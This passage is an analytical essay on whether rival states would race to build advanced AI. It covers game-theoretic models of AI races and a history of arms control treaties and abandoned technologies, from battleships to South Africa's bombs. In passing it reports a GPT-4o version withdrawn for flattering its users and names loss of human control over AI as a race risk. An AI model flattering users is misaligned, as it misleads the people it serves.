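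*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that every team races and examines how careful the teams will be. In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does.

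Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, improves its chance of winning, and the gain is larger when µ is small. It also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The danger grows with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, e.

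Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information can be harmful because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its safety level to stay ahead. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Here only weak teams take risks, and a weak team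 is less likely to win against four others than against one.

This casts some doubt on Kreps's argument that states would be safer if they could see one another's progress. But knowing how close a rival is to AGI is different from knowing that it is keeping to an agreed limit. The model includes no such limit, so its results don't count against inspections to check that states are complying with one. They do suggest that inspectors should reveal as little as possible about how capable each side's AI is.

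Two features of the model limit how far it applies to states. Teams cannot stay out of the race, and teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) consider a disaster no worse than a rival's success. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of a safe victory, and find situations in which one or both states would rather pause.

### Brundage's case against unbridled competition

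Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes a similar case without a formal model. He notes that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers. A country that raced alone might therefore have its lead stolen before it could benefit.

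Brundage expects fierce competition to make four kinds of crisis more likely:

- A "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.
- A pre-emptive war against a state that seems close to a breakthrough.
- A biological attack or cyberattack that uses AI, by a state or by terrorists.
- Loss of human control over a frontier AI system.

If he is right, q in the example covers much more than AI escaping control, so even a government that doubted AI could escape control might put q above 10 percent. But only the extra risk from racing is a reason for restraint, and some of these crises could occur without a race. For instance, terrorists could misuse a model that two cautious states had developed slowly.

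Brundage thinks competition has many benefits and wants it to continue under minimum safety and security standards, with ways to check that everyone follows them and rewards or penalties such as giving or refusing access to advanced chips. States could then compete as long as they met the standards, an option that the two-choice game leaves out. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing alone would also turn the original prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if AI carried no risk. But someone has to impose the penalty, and the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, is unlikely to punish itself.

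### What if leaders don't believe in the danger?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. One sceptical government can be enough to cause a race. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20 percent and Beijing at 5 percent. Beijing then prefers to race whatever Washington does, and if Washington knows this, it will race too. The same happens if the sceptics are in Washington, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. Even suspecting that Beijing is sceptical could lead Washington to race. If Washington thought it 60 percent likely that China's leaders were sceptics, it could put the chance of Chinese restraint at no more than 40 percent, below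 the 44 percent it needs to hold back itself.

Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously are less likely to start a war to prevent it. Such leaders also have less reason to race for it, although they may still compete for ordinary military and economic benefits.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite the first global AI safety summit in 2023, the founding of national AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since rescinded the order. These events show that official concern can rise quickly and can also fall.

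Even leaders who believe in the danger may accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communism. Suppose a government considers losing the race as bad as the disaster itself, and so assigns a payoff of −6 to holding back while its rival races. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, it would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but it would need to be 85 percent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 44 percent, before doing so itself.

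### Factions and other players

Each state is also made up of actors with different interests. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can make quick results more attractive than long-term safety. An AI company might gain a great deal from a race and suffer no more than anyone else from a disaster. If it valued racing alone at 8, it would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint until the risk passed 36 percent. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying that invokes a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups that had inside information and stood to gain.

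Voters may put pressure on governments not to race. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in the forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Whether racing is rational depends on the payoffs to whoever makes the decision, and those could shift with a change of government.

More players make restraint harder. If four rivals are each 80 percent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent. With the payoffs unchanged, that is too low for restraint to be worthwhile at a 20 percent risk. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious player may determine what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could have competed at the frontier.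 Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that compute and talent are highly concentrated. That argument is reasonable for now, but cheaper training would bring in more players.

### Leaders and followers

The example treats the two sides as equals, but one of them is usually ahead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a state should race less when its lead is small. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. They argue that a runner half a mile from the finish may as well run if the opponent is still at the starting line, but that two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

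Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. A leader then has good reason to extend its lead, while two equal rivals gain little from their first efforts because each can match the other. This reasoning depends on the rivals being able to cancel out each other's efforts. If they can't, Goldstein and Salib accept that both should race as fast as possible.

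Roussel and colleagues model what a leader and a follower would each do. A state that "pauses" in their model can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development. The results depend on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two equally strong, hostile states in a contest where the winner gets everything and the stronger side usually wins, their formulas imply that both will race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does but to race if the other races. Above that, each would pause whatever the other did.

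Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader should pause even if the follower races, because it would still have a 62 percent chance of winning. The follower should keep racing against a paused leader until losing control is about 3.6 times as bad. If it were twice as bad, equal rivals could both pause, but a strong leader would pause alone while the follower tried to overtake it, a case Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". To get the follower to pause too, the leader would have to offer it something worth more than its chance of catching up.

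## When have rival states agreed to limit a powerful technology?

Rival states have agreed to limit weapons, each on condition that the others did too. Most of these agreements limited how many weapons a state could own or where it could use them. A few limited development, meaning the research, testing and construction that lead to a better weapon. A slowdown of frontier AI would also be a limit on development. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists arms treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century and finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology unless they had a substitute for it.

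### Battleships after the First World War

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building bigger battleships than any used in the First World War. Each ship in Japan's planned Number 13 class would have displaced 47,500 tonnes and carried 18-inch guns. None of these countries could easily afford them. Japan's navy took up about a third of the national budget, Britain was deep in debt to the United States, and Congress did not want to fund all the ships that the US Navy had already started.

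In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies scrap or abandon 66 ships. The treaty of February 1922 kept most of his plan. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building such ships for ten years, and new ones could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60 percent after Britain and the United States agreed not to add fortifications to most of their islands in the western Pacific. Hughes knew how far Japan would give way because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables.

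The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide because each took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. The five governments also had to tell one another the dimensions of each new ship. Smaller violations were easier to hide. When an Italian cruiser put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff discovered that it was well over the treaty's weight limit.

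The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped almost all battleship building for more than a decade. The US Navy sank its unfinished battleship Washington as a target in 1924, and Japan never began the Number 13 class. But the navies then competed in cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit in 1927, and the powers did not cap cruisers until 1930. The United States and Japan also turned four unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the Second World War. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid the work from foreigners.

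Historians attribute much of the restraint to cost. Cost alone had not stopped the three governments from laying down ships before 1921, but the treaty let each of them save money without falling behind. Its limits on size and guns held back the development of the battleship, although they covered only one familiar kind of ship and did not restrict research on aircraft or submarines.

### The plan to put atomic energy under international control

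The Baruch Plan of 1946, a far more ambitious attempt to limit development, began with a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior US diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. As Emery‑Xu and colleagues recount, the group unanimously saw "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. It believed national rivalry would wreck such a system if each country kept its own uranium plants and merely admitted inspectors. The group proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant.

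Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its handful of bombs only once the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. In July, during the talks, the US military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

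In the 1946 negotiations over the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, the United States would not disarm until it could inspect the Soviet Union, which would not open its territory while only the Americans had the bomb. Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the plan, and many doubt that Stalin would have stopped his own bomb programme on any terms the Americans could have offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and its first reactor started up in the last week of 1946, days before the UN vote on the plan.

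### The test ban of 1963

By the late 1950s nuclear tests were spreading fallout around the world. A large American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both superpowers into looking for something to agree on.

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three visits a year, while President Kennedy wanted at least seven. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for a ban that left underground tests legal. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water,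 which each side could detect from outside the other's territory with aircraft, sensors and satellites.

After signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty made the air cleaner but did little to slow weapons development. The United States carried out 1,030 tests in all and the Soviet Union 715, most of them after 1963. Both sides accepted the treaty because they could still test underground, and Kennedy won over his generals and the Senate by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests.

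Governments agreed in 1996 to ban all nuclear test explosions. The treaty has never entered into force, but only North Korea has openly tested a bomb this century. Small explosions are still hard to prove. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes the head of the test-ban organisation as saying that its sensors had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear test. Inspectors could settle the matter only if the treaty came into force.

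### How many countries have the bomb?

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there could be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook.

The main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons if they worked towards disarmament. All other members promised never to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants, in return for help with nuclear power. Nearly every state in the world joined, so most countries accepted a limit on weapons development that inspectors could check.

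The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had serious failures. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left in 2003 and did the same. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, because until then they had looked mainly at sites that Iraq declared.

It is also unclear how much the treaty contributed to the gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's count. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger, and some of the countries that could have built a bomb never much wanted one. American protection also mattered a great deal. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to end their weapons work. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the treaty worked because the superpowers made it central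 to their foreign policy, offering guarantees to states that complied and threatening those that did not. They also think such treaties appeal to great powers because the treaties preserve their lead. A tenth country getting the bomb would change the balance of power much less than the first country did.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no limit on the arsenals of the five nuclear powers it recognises. The world's stockpile rose to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026. SIPRI expects it to start growing again, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while new ones are entering service faster. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. The other states joined the treaty partly in exchange for disarmament, and they have received little in return.

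### Missile defences and multiple warheads

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating, so defences would drive an arms race in offensive weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a protocol two years later cut this to one site. Both sides used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

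The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the deployment of missile defences and banned developing or testing any based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It is one of the few cases in which superpowers agreed to leave a whole branch of weapons engineering mostly unexplored, and it lasted thirty years. Emery‑Xu and colleagues treat it as a limit on deploying a technology that did not work well anyway. They have a point about the technology's value, since Congress voted to shut down the only American site, in North Dakota, within months of its completion. The treaty survived a clear Soviet violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that American satellites spotted in 1983 and the Soviet government later agreed to tear down. It also survived an attempt by Reagan's officials to reinterpret it so that they could test defences in space. The United States left in 2002,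 when it thought that limited defences might be useful against countries such as North Korea.

The same negotiators failed to stop MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States first tested them in 1968. In 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested its own, proposed banning production and deployment but not testing. Each proposal would have preserved or created an advantage for the side that made it. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. During the 1970s the American arsenal of long-range warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet one roughly tripled.

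The United States had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but it kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty had removed most of that threat. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs. Many people consider them among the most destabilising nuclear weapons because one missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so a government in a crisis may feel that it has to fire first (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Five countries now have MIRVs, and India, Pakistan and North Korea are pursuing them.

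China is an exception. It could have built such missiles from the early 1980s but, according to Kristensen and Korda, did not deploy any until 2014, and still has fewer than it might, although no treaty required this.

### The missiles that both sides destroyed

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began aiming new medium-range missiles at Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American missiles, some of which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. Mass protests against the deployment followed in Europe. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

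The United States and the Soviet Union verified the INF Treaty more thoroughly than any earlier superpower agreement. Each side inspected the other's bases and watched missiles being cut up or blown up. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that great powers have not submitted to monitoring as invasive as that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the INF Treaty and the later inspections of American and Russian chemical weapons are at least partial exceptions.

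The treaty banned producing and flight-testing the missiles as well as owning them, so it limited development in one category. But both sides could still use ships, submarines and aircraft to launch missiles of similar range, and they kept the vast majority of their warheads. Some historians credit Gorbachev, who wanted to escape the expense and danger of the arms race and made most of the concessions. Others think he would have had no reason to bargain if NATO had not deployed its own missiles. Either way, the political change in Moscow came before the treaty.

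In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. China, which had never joined the treaty, had meanwhile built a large force of missiles of the kind it banned. Russia has since fired its intermediate-range Oreshnik missile, armed with conventional warheads, at Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reports that the US military has sent a launcher that the treaty would have prohibited to the Philippines and Japan.

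### What has followed the end of New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Each could own 800 launchers in total, a limit intended to prevent either country from quickly deploying many more weapons. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that both sides would accept such limits because another warhead adds little to a country's security once it is sure that it can retaliate.

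The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how the New START nuclear treaty ended. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years in 2021, but in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. Even so, the US State Department found no large Russian build-up. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, based on its own intelligence, without inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he called for a better one.

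The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, makes a case for letting New START lapse. It argues that Russia had flouted the treaty for years, so extending it would have bound only the United States. It adds that the United States may soon face two nuclear equals. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, likewise think that two-party limits are no longer suitable, and cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that it would be worse to face a rapid Russian build-up at the same time as China's.

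A cap on deployed numbers is easy to undo, because both countries keep thousands of warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimate how many each could add to its existing missiles and bombers:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

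The bombers would take days or weeks, the submarines many months and some of the land-based missiles several years. Together these additions could nearly double the two deployed forces, which SIPRI (2026) puts at 1,770 American and 1,796 Russian warheads. (These totals exceed 1,550 partly because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead.)

No such rush followed immediately. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did, though an American official said he knew of no such agreement. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, which, if accurate, means at least one government began using its new freedom within a week.

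Nuclear diplomacy has been slow. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), did not mention negotiating reductions. China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller, with about 620 warheads against some 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile and 3,700 in America's.

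In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that morning that China would stop building weapons only if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, more than half its stockpile, and that this was hard for him to do.

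### Germ weapons and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The army had spent more than two decades learning to make weapons from diseases such as anthrax and tularaemia. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them back to the side that released them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. British officials, quoted by Emery‑Xu and colleagues, likewise thought germ weapons added a "negligible" deterrent to the hydrogen bomb.

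In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. Its terms go further than those of almost any nuclear treaty, because it bans developing and producing the weapons as well as stockpiling them. It does not ban research, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to Emery‑Xu and colleagues, governments doubted that the ban could be verified but signed anyway because they did not think cheating would seriously threaten them.

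The Soviet government used the Biological Weapons Convention as cover for the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, to work alongside the army's sites. By some estimates, the programme employed as many as 60,000 people at its peak. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons and tried to make some germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

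Some of the scientists involved said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither Nixon's announcement nor the destruction of American stocks could prove that they weren't. Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, and most other countries have never built them. The Biological Weapons Convention probably deserves little of the credit, since Nixon renounced the weapons before it existed and few armies wanted them. But the convention did help make them disreputable, which may be why the Soviet government tried so hard to hide its own.

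### Destroying the chemical weapons

Countries agreed not to use poison gas long before they agreed not to own it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but many governments signed on condition that they could retaliate in kind, and they kept large stocks. The European armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Historians mostly attribute this to fear of retaliation and the difficulty of using gas in a fast-moving war. The protocol did not stop Italy from gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s or Iraq from gassing Iranians in the 1980s, neither of whom could retaliate in kind.

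Countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Unlike the ban on germ weapons, it has an inspection organisation, based in The Hague. Its inspectors watched the destruction of declared stocks and still visit ordinary chemical plants, because the ingredients of nerve gas have many civilian uses. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none did for at least the first 25 years.

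By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia had finished destroying its share of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017, with some foreign funding, and the United States was the last to finish. Both missed the original 2007 deadline by many years because dismantling old shells full of nerve gas is slow and dangerous.

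The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the treaty, later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, but Russia denied it.

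As with germ weapons, the states with the largest stockpiles were already losing interest in chemical weapons. Gas does limited harm to troops with masks and suits, and ageing shells had begun to leak. In 1985, eight years before the convention, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. But other states had less reason to follow, and without inspectors neither superpower could have been confident that the other was destroying its stocks.

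This is probably the best counterexample to the claim by Emery‑Xu and colleagues, since the United States and Russia accepted a ban on development and let foreigners into their weapons depots to enforce it. They could answer that both countries had nuclear weapons and better conventional ones as substitutes. That is true, but it makes their claim hard to test, because a government that gives up a weapon nearly always has some other way to defend itself and would be unlikely to sign otherwise. It may be more useful to ask how good the substitute has to be. In 1922, the major naval powers gave up battleships that their admirals considered the core of a navy, in return for little more than knowing that their rivals were doing the same.

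## Can a technology be abandoned or undone once it exists?

Governments have also given up technologies without signing a treaty, sometimes after years of expensive work. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected about 160 possible cases, though Maas says many need much more analysis. Some are delays, in which a technology arrived years or centuries later than it could have. Some are cases of restraint, in which people held back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Others are cases of abandonment, in which people gave up a technology that already existed.

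In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas gives examples of technologies that were delayed or abandoned. Some delays were accidental. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Bureaucratic infighting held up India's bomb and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. Other technologies were deliberately abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

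Maas thinks people underestimate how often states abandon technologies, partly because unbuilt machines leave little trace. People also tend to assume that a technology a state dropped could never have worked, and that if it could have, the state would have raced to build it.

Social explanations for a technology's decline can also be overstated. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to buyers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. His list also can't show how common restraint is, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that states wanted and built. Individual cases are more useful because the records often show who made the decision and why.

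### The nuclear-powered bomber

A nuclear-powered bomber could in theory have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. The United States began work on one in 1946. According to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress, the country had spent about $1.04 billion by the time the programme ended in March 1961. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground but had not built a prototype aircraft.

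Rivalry kept both the United States and the Soviet Union interested in nuclear-powered bombers. Between July 1955 and March 1957, the US Air Force flew two modified bombers 47 times to test radiation shielding, carrying a small reactor that did not power the aircraft. Soviet intelligence learned of one of these flights and thought it was a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber, according to the CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea*. In December 1958, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing one. According to Ingenium, a Canadian museum organisation, President Eisenhower replied that there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" for this, while a senator claimed that Congress would give him all the money he needed to fly an American nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it helped extend American funding for a few more years, according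 to Aviation Week's retrospective *1958*.

Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in his defence budget message of March 1961, writing that a militarily useful aircraft was still a "very remote" possibility and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers. Kennedy was also buying more Polaris and Minuteman missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union faster than any bomber. The Soviet Union flew a reactor in a modified bomber in the early 1960s but also abandoned the idea, because long-range missiles had made it obsolete.

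The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft programme because of poor results, and having missiles made the decision easy to accept. GAO found that the programme had alternated between basic research and rushing to build a weapon, and that the Pentagon had taken more than two years over one major decision. Better management might have got an aircraft into the air, but it would still have had to compete with missiles. The United States kept most of what it had learned. Kennedy moved the work on reactors and heat-resistant materials to the Atomic Energy Commission, which later used it to develop reactors for space.

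### The American supersonic airliner

Foreign competition also drove American work on a supersonic airliner, as Aviation Week (1963) reported. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, with the government paying most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract with a design larger and faster than Concorde, but never finished a prototype. The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969.

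In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the development of an American supersonic airliner, with the Senate voting 51 to 46, even though President Nixon and the industry warned that stopping would hand the market to foreigners. The programme had cost about $1 billion. Opponents objected to subsidising fast travel for the rich, and scientists had begun to worry about damage to the upper atmosphere. The most familiar complaint was about sonic booms. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise.

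The decision to abandon the American supersonic airliner was political, and cost was one of its opponents' best arguments. Two rival programs had already flown supersonic airliners, so building one was clearly possible. Their lead turned out to be worth little, since only 14 Concordes entered airline service and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

A state can stop developing a technology while its rivals continue, as the United States did when Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner in 1971. But Congress was risking only jobs, exports and prestige, and its members might have voted differently if they had thought the country's safety was at stake. The country also kept its knowledge of supersonic flight, since its armed forces went on flying supersonic jets. The government banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but in June 2025 President Trump ordered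 regulators to lift the ban.

### Making rain as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly scattered silver iodide into clouds over Laos and nearby areas to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. After more than 2,600 flights, military analysts estimated that rainfall had risen by up to 30 percent in some places, but nobody could be sure how much rain would have fallen anyway.

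Newspapers revealed the operation in 1971 and 1972, and senators who had known nothing about it demanded a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted a treaty, which opened for signature in 1977. It forbids hostile changes to the environment whose effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Embarrassment over the operation, and fear that a more powerful version might do something like cause a drought, made a ban attractive. Armies lost little by accepting it because the results had been poor.

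Even so, governments gave up only one use of the technology. The treaty permits research and peaceful cloud seeding, and the United States and China still seed clouds to get more rain or snow. Their pilots and equipment could do the same in a war.

### South Africa's nuclear bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six finished bombs and parts for a seventh, all of a simple design similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that September, ordered the programme to close. Technicians melted down the uranium and destroyed the design documents, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. International inspectors compared the uranium with production records and found no sign that any was missing.

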